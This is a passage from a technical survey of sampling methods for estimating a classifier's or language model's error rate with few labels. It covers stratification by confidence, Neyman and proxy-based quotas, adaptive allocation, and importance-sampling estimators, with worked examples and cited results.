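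This fits what Kumar and Raj found when they varied the number of strata from two to ten. Adding strata did not always help, and the variance changed little once there were enough of them. Fogliato and colleagues always used ten and expected that more would further improve proportional allocation.

The label budget limits the number of strata, because the usual estimate of the standard error divides by n_g − 1 and so requires at least two labels in every stratum. An evaluator with 200 labels could therefore have at most 100 strata, and would have little reason to use many more than ten.

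### Grouping by features or by predicted errors

The choice of score has mattered more than the choice of boundaries. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, on 34 image-classification tasks. They used k-means to form strata in three ways. The first clustered images by the features CLIP computes from them, the second by the small model's confidence in its answer, and the third by the probability that a larger CLIP, used as a surrogate, assigned to the small model's answer. With proportional allocation, their results for each task give the following relative efficiencies.

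| Basis for the strata | Median over 34 tasks | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image features | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| The target model's confidence | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| The surrogate's predictions | 1.64 | 5.6 |

Clustering by features usually gains little because images can look alike without being equally hard. A cluster of dog photographs may contain easy and difficult ones in the same proportions as the rest of the pool. One exception is a task about distances in driving scenes, where features gave an efficiency of 1.45 while the two kinds of prediction gave less than 1.1.

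The paper's main reported gain of about ten times required unequal quotas as well as good strata, and the largest gain it lists for any single task is 9.1 times. On 11 of the 34 tasks, even the surrogate's predictions improved efficiency by less than 8%. One of these was DMLab Frames, a set of images from a simulated environment, where the predictions for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped. Calibrating the surrogate's predictions requires labels, and Fogliato and colleagues used half of each dataset for it, but it made almost no difference under proportional allocation.

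Both studies found that stratification helps more when the target model is more accurate. Kumar and Raj trained three classifiers on progressively less data, with accuracies of 88%, 77% and 67%, and the variance reduction shrank as accuracy fell. This comparison used unequal quotas, as did the paper's best results, which were reductions of over 65%. A poorly trained classifier probably has less informative scores as well as more errors. The pattern can't continue all the way to perfect accuracy, because proportional allocation helps little when errors are very rare.

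The gains from stratification also tend to shrink on unfamiliar data. Fogliato and colleagues trained classifiers on wildlife photographs and on microscope images of cells, then tested them on images that resembled the training data and on images that differed from it. Stratification was generally more efficient on the familiar images.

### Models that fit the new data poorly

Li and colleagues reported a more serious failure. They divided a pool of handwritten digits into three strata by the model's confidence and estimated accuracy from samples of 35 to 180 labels. The method worked well when the models suited the data, with relative efficiencies of 2.6, 2.7 and 5.1 for three networks. They then trained three more networks on data with the labels of two digits, such as 0 and 8, swapped. These networks were right on 77% to 80% of the test images, and the method's estimates of their accuracy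 had about three to four times the variance of estimates from simple random sampling. Li and colleagues concluded that the confidence of a badly fitted model can't be trusted.

The way they distributed the labels explains most of this failure. The most confident stratum held 80% of the pool but received only 20% of the labels, and the other two strata, with 10% of the pool each, received 40% each. If confidence had been completely worthless, these quotas would have multiplied the variance by

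0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

The measured figures were 3.26, 3.84 and 2.92. With the same strata and proportional allocation, the variance would have been about the same as for simple random sampling, or lower. The experiment is therefore a good reason to be careful with unequal quotas when a model may not suit its new data, but it is little evidence against grouping by confidence.

Li and colleagues' own solution was to stop using confidence and choose a sample that resembles the pool. Their *cross-entropy-based sampling* looks at the network's last hidden layer and divides the output range of each neuron into 20 sections. The share of the pool that falls into each section gives a profile of how the neuron behaves. The procedure starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that brings the sample's profiles closest to the pool's, and repeats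 this until the budget runs out. The measure of closeness is the *cross-entropy*,

−Σ P_pool log P_sample,

which the method averages over the neurons. For a given pool it is lowest when the two profiles match. The accuracy estimate is the plain average over the sample.

The relative efficiency ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 across 20 experiments, and from 2.0 to 2.6 for the three networks with swapped labels. The smallest gain was for a network with 98.7% accuracy. The method also worked for steering-angle models, which have no confidence scores to group by. Selecting 100 inputs took 8 seconds for a small digit classifier and 7 minutes for a large image classifier.

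Unlike stratified sampling, this method isn't guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate. Li and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but their argument assumes that the sample reproduces the pool's distribution exactly. The procedure keeps only the best of 300 groups, so some inputs are more likely to be selected than others, and the plain average doesn't correct for this. Gini and Galvani's choice of census districts had the same weakness. Any bias was evidently small in these experiments, since the reported errors include it, but it could be larger for other models.

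### Results since 2025

Recent studies support proportional allocation as a safe choice, but most of the gains are modest. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, formed strata from simple properties of the inputs or predictions. On four public datasets, proportional allocation had relative efficiencies between 0.95 and 1.24. The figures below 1 came from grouping handwritten digits by predicted class and were within the simulation's margin of error. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, grouping by predicted class and model version gave relative efficiencies of 2.4 to 2.6. A crude grouping can therefore help a lot when it happens to separate the cases where errors concentrate.

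For language models, the gains have been smaller than the best results on images. The shares of variance explained in Choi and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' simulations imply that 200 stratified labels give about as precise an estimate as 250 and 220 random ones, respectively. That saving is worthwhile if the scores already exist, because proportional allocation takes almost no extra work. It may not justify generating ten extra answers to every question in the pool.

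## Deciding how many tests each group gets

In the example, proportional allocation assigns 140 of the 200 labels to the confident group, where the model is nearly always right, and only 20 to the unsure group. With so few labels, the unsure group's sample error rate could easily come out at 50% or 70% when the true rate is 60%. Moving some labels from the confident group to the unsure group makes the overall estimate more precise. *Neyman allocation* determines how many to move by giving each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes.

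### The best quotas

Let S_g = √(p_g(1 − p_g)) be the standard deviation of outcomes in stratum g. The variance of the stratified estimate is then

Σ W_g² S_g² / n_g,

and the evaluator wants the quotas n_g that make it smallest while adding up to n. Raising a stratum's quota from n_g to n_g + 1 reduces the variance by

W_g² S_g² / (n_g(n_g + 1)),

which is roughly the square of W_g S_g / n_g. At the best quotas, an extra label must be worth the same in every stratum, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving one. W_g S_g / n_g is therefore the same everywhere, so

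n_g = n × W_g S_g / Σ W_h S_h,

where the sum runs over all the strata. Putting these quotas back into the formula gives the lowest possible variance, (Σ W_g S_g)² / n.

| Group | W | S | W × S | Proportional quota | Neyman quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.098 | 140 | 86 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 40 | 71 |
| Unsure | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.049 | 20 | 43 |

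The last W × S column adds up to 0.227, so the standard error is 0.227 / √200, or 1.61 points, compared with 1.87 under proportional allocation. The 200 labels now give the same precision as about 390 random ones, up from 290. Under the proportional quotas, one more label in the unsure group would have reduced the variance almost 12 times as much as one more in the confident group. The confident group still gets the most labels because it makes up 70% of the pool, so a mistake about its error rate shifts the overall estimate more than the same mistake in a smaller group.

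Neyman allocation beats proportional allocation by

(1/n) Σ W_g (S_g − S̄)²,

where S̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. The saving therefore depends on how much the standard deviations differ, which is not the same as how much the error rates differ. For right-or-wrong outcomes, S is 0.14 at an error rate of 2%, 0.40 at 20%, 0.49 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%. It changes quickly when errors are rare and hardly at all in the middle of the range, so unequal quotas pay off mainly when a large group has very few errors.

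Neyman used unequal quotas in a survey of the Polish working class because some districts had many workers and others almost none. He advised against leaving out the districts with few workers, since together they could hold as many workers as the rest. An evaluator has the same reason to keep testing the high-confidence group, where errors are rare but could add up to a large share of the total.

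The quotas don't need to be exact. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of business surveys, considers quotas between the proportional and Neyman ones and proves that the variance barely changes near the best choice. In the example, quotas halfway between the two (113, 56 and 31 labels) give a standard error of 1.66 points and achieve about four fifths of the possible reduction in variance.

This tolerance is useful because the formula sets quotas from the groups' standard deviations, which depend on the error rates that the evaluator is collecting labels to estimate. The evaluator can guess the standard deviations in advance, estimate them from a pilot sample, or revise the quotas as labels arrive.

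### Quotas from a proxy

The simplest proxy is the model's own confidence. If it averages 80% in some group, the evaluator sets S to √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. Suppose the model in the example were overconfident and reported 99%, 98% and 97% for the three groups. The quotas would be 121, 49 and 30, and the standard error would be 1.70 points, still lower than with proportional quotas. But if it reported 99.9% for the confident group and accurate figures for the others, the confident group would get only 29 labels and the standard error would rise to 2.07 points. On the image tasks Fogliato and colleagues studied, quotas based on a model's predictions sometimes did far better than proportional ones and sometimes did worse than simple random sampling.

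Liu and colleagues designed a more cautious proxy for language models, using a smaller surrogate model:

1. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. The evaluator forms five strata by semantic entropy. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size.
3. For each stratum, the evaluator computes c_g, the surrogate's average self-consistency.
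4. The quotas are proportional to W_g × (√(c_g(1 − c_g)) + 0.75).

The rest is ordinary stratified sampling, so the estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is useless.

The formula uses the surrogate's agreement with itself as a stand-in for the target's accuracy. In the zero-entropy stratum all ten answers agree, so the square root is zero, and without the constant 0.75 the stratum would get no tests. The constant also keeps the quotas fairly close to proportional. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.25 / 0.75, or 1.67, times another's. True Neyman allocation in the hypothetical pool samples the unsure group at 3.5 times the rate of the confident group. Adding 0.75 to that pool's true standard deviations would give quotas of 128, 47 and 25 and a standard error of 1.75 points, which achieves a little under half of the possible reduction in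 variance.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, with 3,000 simulated samples for each setting. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MMBench has questions about images. For each benchmark, the table shows how many labels each method needed to reach one fixed mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Simple random sampling | Proxy quotas | Saving |
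| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving in labels was 22.9%, or a relative efficiency of about 1.3. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than for simple random sampling.

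To measure how much of this came from the quotas, they kept the same strata and changed only the allocation rule. The figures below are averages over budgets from 50 to 800 labels on MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target.

| Quotas proportional to | Mean squared error, relative to simple random sampling |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (equal quotas) | 90.9% |
| Stratum size | 91.4% |
| Square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
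| Size times the proxy | 83.7% |
| Size times the true standard deviation | 82.8% |

Grouping and unequal quotas contributed about equally. The proxy nearly tied with the ideal quotas despite the limit of 1.67, which is consistent with the variance being flat near its minimum. Single comparisons in this experiment are noisy. With 100 labels, for example, the proxy appeared to beat the ideal quotas by five percentage points, which must be chance. Liu and colleagues also picked the constant on this benchmark, although its exact value mattered little. Constants between 0.5 and 1 gave averages of 83.7% to 84.0%, and a constant of 5, which makes the quotas almost proportional, gave 87.6%.

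Their importance-sampling variants used a weighting scheme called the LURE estimator and did no better than simple random sampling with either token-level or semantic entropy. They explain that a question the surrogate finds easy is unlikely to be selected and so has a large weight. If the target gets it wrong, that one error shifts the estimate a long way. In the stratified method, all the questions in a stratum have the same weight, and the constant keeps any weight from being much larger than another. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from the constant rather than the strata.

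### Quotas from a pilot sample

An evaluator who doesn't trust a proxy can use some of the labels on a *pilot sample*, estimate each stratum's standard deviation from it, and use the estimates to divide the remaining labels. Choi and colleagues describe a version with ten pilot labels per stratum, which would take 30 of the 200 labels in the example.

Ten labels are too few to measure an error rate of 2%. In 82% of pilots, the ten labels from the confident group would include no errors. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would give no further labels to that group, which is 70% of the pool. Choi and colleagues prevent this by adding half an error and half a correct answer to each group's counts, so that no errors in ten becomes an estimated rate of 4.5%. Even with this correction, the quotas are unstable. With two errors in the middle group's pilot and six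 in the unsure group's, the confident group would get 89 of the remaining 170 labels if its own ten labels included no errors, and 110 if they included one.

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows when such instability outweighs the benefit. The paper studies experiments with a treated group and a control group, which is mathematically the same as dividing labels between two strata of equal size. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, quotas based on the pilot were worse than an even split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrowed to 0.81 to 1.23. Two strata with error rates of 20% and 40% have a ratio of 0.82, so quotas based on a pilot of 20 would probably be worse than an even split. Cai and Rafi also found that pilots have to be larger when outcomes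 have heavy tails. Rare errors are an extreme case, since nearly all the outcomes are 0 and a few are 1.

*When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to "trusting a small estimate", not to large variance in the population. One remedy is to set a minimum quota for every group. Another, supported by Cai and Rafi's simulations, is to shift the estimated quotas towards an even split.

Pilots can also bias the estimate if the evaluator pools the pilot labels with the later ones to compute each stratum's error rate, because the pilot's results influence how many later labels there are. In the example, if the evaluator uses the estimated standard deviations unadjusted, a pilot with no errors in the confident group ends sampling there, leaving an estimate of 0%. A pilot with one error leads to about 105 more labels, which pull the estimate down from 10% to about 2.7%. The evaluator therefore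 corrects estimates that start too high but keeps those that start too low. The group's average estimate is about 0.5% instead of 2%, which lowers the estimated error rate of the whole pool by about one percentage point. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured biases of up to 1.83 points from pooling under a less extreme allocation rule.

Choi and colleagues remove the bias by using the pilot labels only for the inputs they belong to. If a stratum of N_g inputs had X_g errors among its m_g pilot labels, and the later labels have an error rate of q̂_g, the estimate for the stratum is

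(X_g + (N_g − m_g) q̂_g) / N_g.

The quotas are fixed once the pilot ends, and the later labels are a random sample of the remaining inputs, so the estimate is correct on average. But ten labels out of 7,000 inputs contribute almost nothing to the estimate when each represents only its own input. Even if the pilot gave the exact standard deviations, the other 170 labels would give a standard error of 1.74 points, and half of the intended reduction in variance would be lost to the pilot.

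### Updating the quotas with every label

The evaluator can also choose the stratum for each label after seeing all the earlier ones. If the standard deviations were known, the next label should go to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most, which is the one with the largest W_g² S_g² / (n_g(n_g + 1)). Each additional label in a stratum reduces the variance by less than the one before, so choosing the largest reduction every time produces the best whole-number quotas for any budget.

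An evaluator who follows this rule can stop at any point, as Kadane showed in *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* (2005). The work came from an audit of a government database, where the variances and relative costs of the strata were easier to guess than the absolute costs. If labels cost more in some strata, the evaluator divides each stratum's gain by the cost of a label there, and a stratum whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many.

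*Plug-in greedy* allocation applies the same rule with the standard deviations estimated so far. It fails badly for right-or-wrong outcomes. If the first labels in a group all agree, the group's estimated standard deviation is zero, so the evaluator never samples it again and never corrects the estimate. After two labels per group, this would happen to the confident group 96% of the time and to the unsure group 52% of the time.

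Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, adapted two methods from *bandit* problems, in which a player has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while already playing them. In *explore-then-commit*, the evaluator spends a fixed fraction of the budget equally across the strata, estimates the variances once, and then follows the greedy rule. The *upper confidence bound* method starts with two labels per stratum and updates the estimates after every label, but adds a bonus for uncertainty. The next label goes to the stratum with the largest value of

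(W_g² / (n_g(n_g + 1))) × (Ŝ_g² + c√(log n / n_g)),

where Ŝ_g² is the estimated variance and c is a constant. A stratum with few labels has a large bonus, so two agreeing labels can't rule it out.

For k strata and a budget of n tests, Yu and colleagues proved that both methods exceed the ideal variance by at most a constant times k log n / n², and that no method can guarantee an excess smaller than order k / n². The ideal variance shrinks more slowly, as 1/n, so the excess becomes negligible relative to it as the budget grows. They assume the outcomes in every stratum vary by at least some minimum amount, which makes the guarantee weak for strata with almost no errors.

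In a simulation with ten strata, the upper confidence bound method came close to the ideal. Explore-then-commit started well, but its results moved towards those of simple random sampling, and the greedy rule was the worst. The pattern was similar for an image classifier on ImageNet, although the advantage over simple random sampling shrank as the sample grew. Yu and colleagues compared the methods by variance alone. They treated the estimates as unbiased, even though the estimates pool labels that influenced the quotas.

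Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, replaced the bonus with random draws, a technique called Thompson sampling. The evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's variance, with its scale set at

(ν₀s₀² + (n_g − 1)Ŝ_g²) / (ν₀ + n_g − 1),

where s₀² is an initial guess and ν₀ is the number of observations that the guess is worth. Before each label, the evaluator draws one variance at random from every stratum's distribution and applies the greedy rule to the draws. The distribution is wide for a stratum with few labels, so it sometimes produces a large draw and the evaluator returns to that stratum. As the labels accumulate, the distributions narrow and the quotas converge on Neyman's.

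Morikawa and colleagues measured how far each rule fell short of the ideal quotas, using budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels. They tested the rules on five simulated strata with error rates from 2% to 35%, and on a real classifier of online comments. For the classifier, they grouped the comments by its confidence into five strata of roughly equal size, with error rates from 2.1% to 31.2%. The table gives each rule's mean squared error divided by that of the ideal quotas, so lower is better.

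| Rule | Simulated errors | Comment classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Gradient steps with a minimum sampling rate | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal quotas | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then fixed quotas | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in greedy | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

The last two rules did worse relative to the ideal allocation as the labeling budget for the comment classifier grew. Once an evaluator stops sampling a stratum, the error there stays the same, while the error of the ideal estimate continues to shrink. With 2,000 labels, the ideal quota for the least confident fifth of the comments was 703. TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average, and the greedy rule gave it 1,506.

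The greedy rule fails mainly when the pilot is tiny and outcomes are yes-or-no. When Morikawa and colleagues simulated continuous outcomes, the rule was 1.7 to 3 times worse than the ideal after two initial labels per group, but within 2% of it after five. With yes-or-no outcomes, though, a model with a 2% error rate in a group would still get all five pilot cases right about 90% of the time.

The table omits proportional allocation, the natural alternative to TS-Neyman. For the comment classifier, equal quotas are nearly the same as proportional allocation because the strata are about the same size, and TS-Neyman's mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal quotas. In the simulation, the stratum sizes and error rates imply that proportional allocation would have scored about 1.14, as good as TS-Neyman at its worst budget and better than every other rule tested. TS-Neyman also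 needs each label before it can choose the next input, which is awkward if experts return their labels in batches.

### When proportional allocation is wiser

Proportional allocation is the better choice when the strata have similar standard deviations. If every stratum's error rate lies between 20% and 80%, ideal quotas reduce the variance by at most about 1.2% relative to proportional allocation. Choi and colleagues' simulation with GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro came close to this. With 200 labels, ideal quotas would have lowered the typical error only from 2.46 points to 2.41, a 4% reduction in variance. Estimating those quotas with a pilot of ten labels per stratum would use at least a tenth of the budget. Equal quotas raised the typical error to 4.56 points because they put too many labels in small strata.

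Proportional allocation is also wiser when the evaluator has no evidence that the proxy tracks the real variation in outcomes, because it has no comparable risk of increasing the error. Liu, Zou and colleagues used an automatic score to set quotas for evaluating 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional quotas, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

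A third case is when the same sample must be used to estimate several quantities, such as accuracy, the rate of harmful answers and the average quality of explanations. The best quotas for estimating one of these can be poor for another. Neyman made the same point about surveys whose questions are not closely related, or not yet decided, and called proportional quotas "the best that one could advise in the most general case".

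## Giving inputs unequal chances of selection

In a stratified sample, every input in a stratum has the same chance of selection, even if the model was 55% confident about one and 70% confident about another. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator gives each input its own chance of selection instead of grouping inputs into strata. The chance is usually higher for inputs the model is more likely to get wrong. The evaluator then multiplies each sampled outcome by a *weight* inversely proportional to that input's chance of selection.

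### Sampling with and without replacement

The mathematics is simplest if the evaluator draws one input at a time and puts it back before the next draw. Let q_i be the chance that a draw picks input i, so that the N chances add up to 1. After n draws, the estimated error rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ z_i / (N q_i),

where the sum runs over the draws and an input drawn twice counts twice. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which Hansen and Hurwitz (1943), in *On the Theory of Sampling from Finite Populations*, introduced for surveys. To see that it is unbiased, multiply each possible result of a single draw by its chance and add them up:

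Σ q_i × z_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) Σ z_i = p.

The selection chances cancel, so the result is correct on average whatever the chances are, as long as every input the model gets wrong has some chance of selection. The average of n such draws is also correct on average.

If the evaluator draws an input a second time, the label is free but provides no new information. Sampling without replacement avoids such repeats. Let π_i be the chance that input i ends up somewhere in the sample. The estimator that Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed for this case is

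p̂ = (1/N) Σ z_i / π_i,

where the sum runs over the sample. For the proof, let I_i equal 1 if input i is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then (1/N) Σ I_i z_i / π_i, summed over the whole pool. Only the I_i are random, and the average of I_i is π_i, so

E[p̂] = (1/N) Σ π_i z_i / π_i = p.

This holds even if the selection of one input affects the chances of the others.

It is difficult to draw a sample in which each input has its intended chance of selection. Suppose an evaluator wants to pick two of three inputs with chances in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, which means 100%, 67% and 33%. Picking one input in that ratio and then a second from the remaining two gives chances of 85%, 73% and 42%, so weights based on the intended chances would bias the estimate. Horvitz and Thompson described two sampling schemes but conceded that both had limited application.

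Two practical methods appeared in 1962. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, studied a systematic one. The evaluator puts the inputs in random order and lays them end to end along a line of length n, giving each a segment as long as its intended chance of selection, π_i. They pick a random starting point between 0 and 1, then select the inputs at that point and at one-unit steps after it. An input with a segment of length 0.03 therefore has a 3% chance of being selected.

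Rao, Hartley and Cochran proposed a method that also makes it easy to estimate the standard error:

1. Divide the pool at random into n groups, preferably of equal size.
2. In each group, add up the intended chances q_i and call the total Q.
3. Draw one input from each group, giving each input a chance of q_i / Q.
4. Multiply each outcome by Q / q_i, add up the results and divide by N.

Within any group, the average of z_i × Q / q_i is the number of errors in that group, by the same cancellation as before, so the estimated total is correct on average for every possible grouping. In the pool of 10,000, the evaluator would form 200 random groups of 50 and label one input from each. Unlike a stratum, each group is a random mixture of confident and unsure inputs.

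With equal groups, the standard error is the Hansen–Hurwitz standard error multiplied by the same finite-pool correction as for simple random sampling. For 200 labels from 10,000 inputs, this correction reduces the standard error by 1%, so the remaining calculations use the simpler formula for sampling with replacement.

### The square-root rule

Because the draws are independent, the variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is the variance of a single draw divided by n:

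Var(p̂) = (1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ z_i / q_i − p² ],

where the sum runs over the whole pool. (For outcomes of 0 or 1, z_i² equals z_i.)

An evaluator who already knew the outcomes could make the variance zero by sampling in proportion to the loss. Here, that means sampling only the inputs the model gets wrong, each with equal probability. With 1,140 errors in the pool of 10,000, every draw would give an estimate of 1,140 / 10,000, or 11.4%, so one draw would be enough. Practical rules try to approximate this ideal without knowing the outcomes in advance.

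In practice the evaluator has, at best, the probability e_i that the model is wrong about input i. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the part of the variance that depends on the chances is Σ e_i / q_i. Raising q_i slightly reduces this sum at a rate of e_i / q_i². At the best choice that rate must be the same for every input, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by raising one chance and lowering another. It follows that

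q_i ∝ √e_i.

Survey statisticians have derived rules like this square-root rule since the 1940s. Hansen and Hurwitz's *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (1949) gave a method for finding the selection probabilities that minimise the variance at a fixed cost.

In the example, the model is 30 times as likely to be wrong on an unsure input as on a confident one, so the rule makes unsure inputs √30, or about 5.5, times as likely to be selected. The table compares this rule with selection in proportion to e itself. In a simple random sample of 200, each input would represent 50 inputs in the pool.

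| Group | Draws under √e | Each stands for | Draws under e | Each stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 74.5 | 94 | 24.6 | 285 |
| Middle | 67.3 | 30 | 70.2 | 28.5 |
| Unsure | 58.3 | 17 | 105.3 | 9.5 |

Under the square-root rule, the variance is

(1/n) [ (average of √e)² − p² ].

The average of √e over the pool is 0.266, so the variance is (0.0707 − 0.0130) / 200 and the standard error is 1.70 points. The relative efficiency is 1.75, so the 200 labels give the same precision as a simple random sample of 350.

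### Why sampling in proportion to error probability gains nothing

It may seem more natural to make an input that is twice as likely to be wrong twice as likely to be selected. On average, this gives exactly the same variance as simple random sampling. To see why, consider selection in proportion to e raised to some power a. The average variance is

(1/n) [ (average of e^a) × (average of e^(1−a)) − p² ].

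The variance is the same for a power of a as for a power of 1 − a. A power of 0 gives every input the same chance, which is simple random sampling, and a power of 1 makes the chance proportional to e. In both cases the variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error in the example is 2.25 points. The variance is lowest at a power of ½, where the chance is proportional to the square root of e. Powers of ¼ and ¾ both give a standard error of 1.83 points, and any power above 1 is worse than simple random sampling.

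Proportional selection comes from surveys, where it works well. A large town usually has more unemployed people than a village, roughly in proportion to its population. If a statistician selects places in proportion to population and divides each count by the place's chance of selection, the results are similar across places. A test outcome, however, is either 0 or 1, so for an input with a 2% chance of error it is never close to 0.02. When such an input turns out to be wrong, dividing by its small chance of selection produces a very large value.

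In the example, selecting inputs in proportion to e draws about 25 from the confident group. In 61% of samples, none of these inputs is an error, so the estimate leaves out all 140 errors in that group. Each error drawn from the group counts as 285 errors and raises the estimated error rate by 2.85 points. This extra noise exactly cancels the gain from sampling the other groups more heavily.

This matters because proportional selection is common. Guerriero and colleagues, for example, select inputs in proportion to 1 minus the model's confidence. If the confidence is well calibrated, this equals the error probability, and their scheme for sampling with replacement has the same expected variance as the baseline. Overconfidence can reduce the variance. If the model's confidences were 99%, 98% and 97% for the three groups, the selection chances would be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The square-root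 rule gives the ideal ratio, about 1 : 3.2 : 5.5, while selecting in proportion to the true error rates gives 1 : 10 : 30. The overconfident model's ratio is closer to the ideal, and the standard error is 1.77 points. But an evaluator can't count on a model being overconfident by the right amount.

A similar problem arises in active learning, where researchers choose which inputs to label for training a model. Imberg et al. (2020), in *Optimal Sampling in Unbiased Active Learning*, argue against the common belief that an input's chance of selection should be proportional to the uncertainty of its label. On some of their datasets, sampling by uncertainty did worse than simple random sampling.

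For losses that can take more than two values, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, describe a 2021 rule by Kossen and colleagues, which uses the root mean square of the loss L that a surrogate model predicts:

q_i ∝ √E[L_i²].

For right-or-wrong outcomes this is √e again. Suppose the evaluator knows that one answer will lose exactly 0.2 points, while another has a 20% chance of losing a full point. Both have an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has a root mean square loss of 0.45, so it should be 2.2 times as likely to be selected. If every loss were known exactly, like the first, the rule would be the same as selecting in proportion to expected loss.

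### Counting errors or correct answers

An evaluator estimating accuracy might weight the correct answers instead of the errors. The choice makes no difference in a simple random sample, because the proportions of errors and correct answers always add up to 1. In an importance sample, the weighted totals need not add up to 1, so the choice matters a great deal.

With the square-root sample from the example, estimating accuracy by weighting the errors gives a standard error of 1.70 points, while weighting the correct answers gives 5.54. Nearly all the draws from the confident group are correct answers, and each represents 94 inputs. The number of these draws varies by about seven from sample to sample, and seven extra confident inputs in place of others can add more than five points to the accuracy estimated from correct answers. About 2% of samples would give an estimate above 100%. The estimate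 from the errors is much less sensitive to this variation because most errors come from the other two groups and have small weights.

The square-root rule minimises the variance of the estimated error rate. The corresponding rule for estimating the rate of correct answers is to select inputs in proportion to √(1 − e), which puts most of the draws in the confident group. Even then the standard error would be 2.11 points, so it is better to estimate the error rate and subtract it from 1, as Guerriero and colleagues do.

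### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The *self-normalised* estimator avoids the choice. It divides the weighted errors by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by the number of draws:

p̂ = Σ w_i z_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = 1 / (N q_i).

If the sample contains too many confident inputs, the weighted total of correct answers and the sum of the weights are both too high, so dividing the first by the second cancels most of the excess. The estimated accuracy and error rate now always add up to 100%, and both stay between 0 and 100%. For the square-root sample, both have a standard error of about 1.92 points.

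That is much better than 5.54 but worse than 1.70. Dividing by the sum of the weights helps only if the weighted total tends to be high when the sum is high. In the example, the correlation between the weighted total and the sum is 0.96 for correct answers and −0.26 for errors. A sample with many confident inputs has a high sum of weights but tends to contain fewer errors, so dividing lowers an estimate that is already too low. If the scores did not predict errors at all, the errors would be spread evenly over the weights, and dividing would help the error count too.

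Dividing introduces a small bias, because the numerator and denominator depend on the same draws and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The bias shrinks as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. With 200 labels in the example, the estimated error rate is too high by about 0.05 points on average, which is negligible next to the standard error of 1.92 points.

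Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, worked out the best selection chances for this estimator. For large samples, its variance depends on how far each outcome lies from the overall error rate R, so the outcome z in the earlier derivation becomes z − R. An input with error probability e has a squared deviation of (1 − R)² with probability e and R² otherwise. The average is (1 − 2R)e + R², so

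q_i ∝ √( (1 − 2R) e_i + R² ).

Since the true values of e and R are unknown, Sawade and colleagues estimate both from the model's own probabilities. If R is 50%, every input gets the same chance. If R is low, uncertain inputs get higher chances, but inputs the model is completely sure about still get a chance proportional to R. The plain square-root rule would never select those inputs, so the estimate would miss any errors among them.

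In the example, this formula gives an average of 88 draws to the confident group, 61 to the middle group and 51 to the unsure group. The standard error is 1.90 points, only slightly lower than the 1.92 from the square-root sample with the same estimator. For a pool like this one, an evaluator who wants only the accuracy would do better to weight the errors without dividing. *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, a doctoral thesis (Sawade, 2013), notes that the undivided estimator is unbiased but often has a larger error in practice. In the example, whether its error is larger depends on whether the evaluator weights errors or correct answers.

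Sawade and colleagues tested their method on a spam filter trained on emails received up to February 2008 and used on later ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. With 70 labels, the method estimated the error rate about as accurately as simple random sampling did with 200. It was also significantly more accurate than random sampling for classifiers that distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s, trained on one collection of images and tested on another. The advantage grew with the average probability that the model assigned to the correct labels, and disappeared when that average was below about 0.6. For very overconfident classifiers, the method did worse than simple random sampling.

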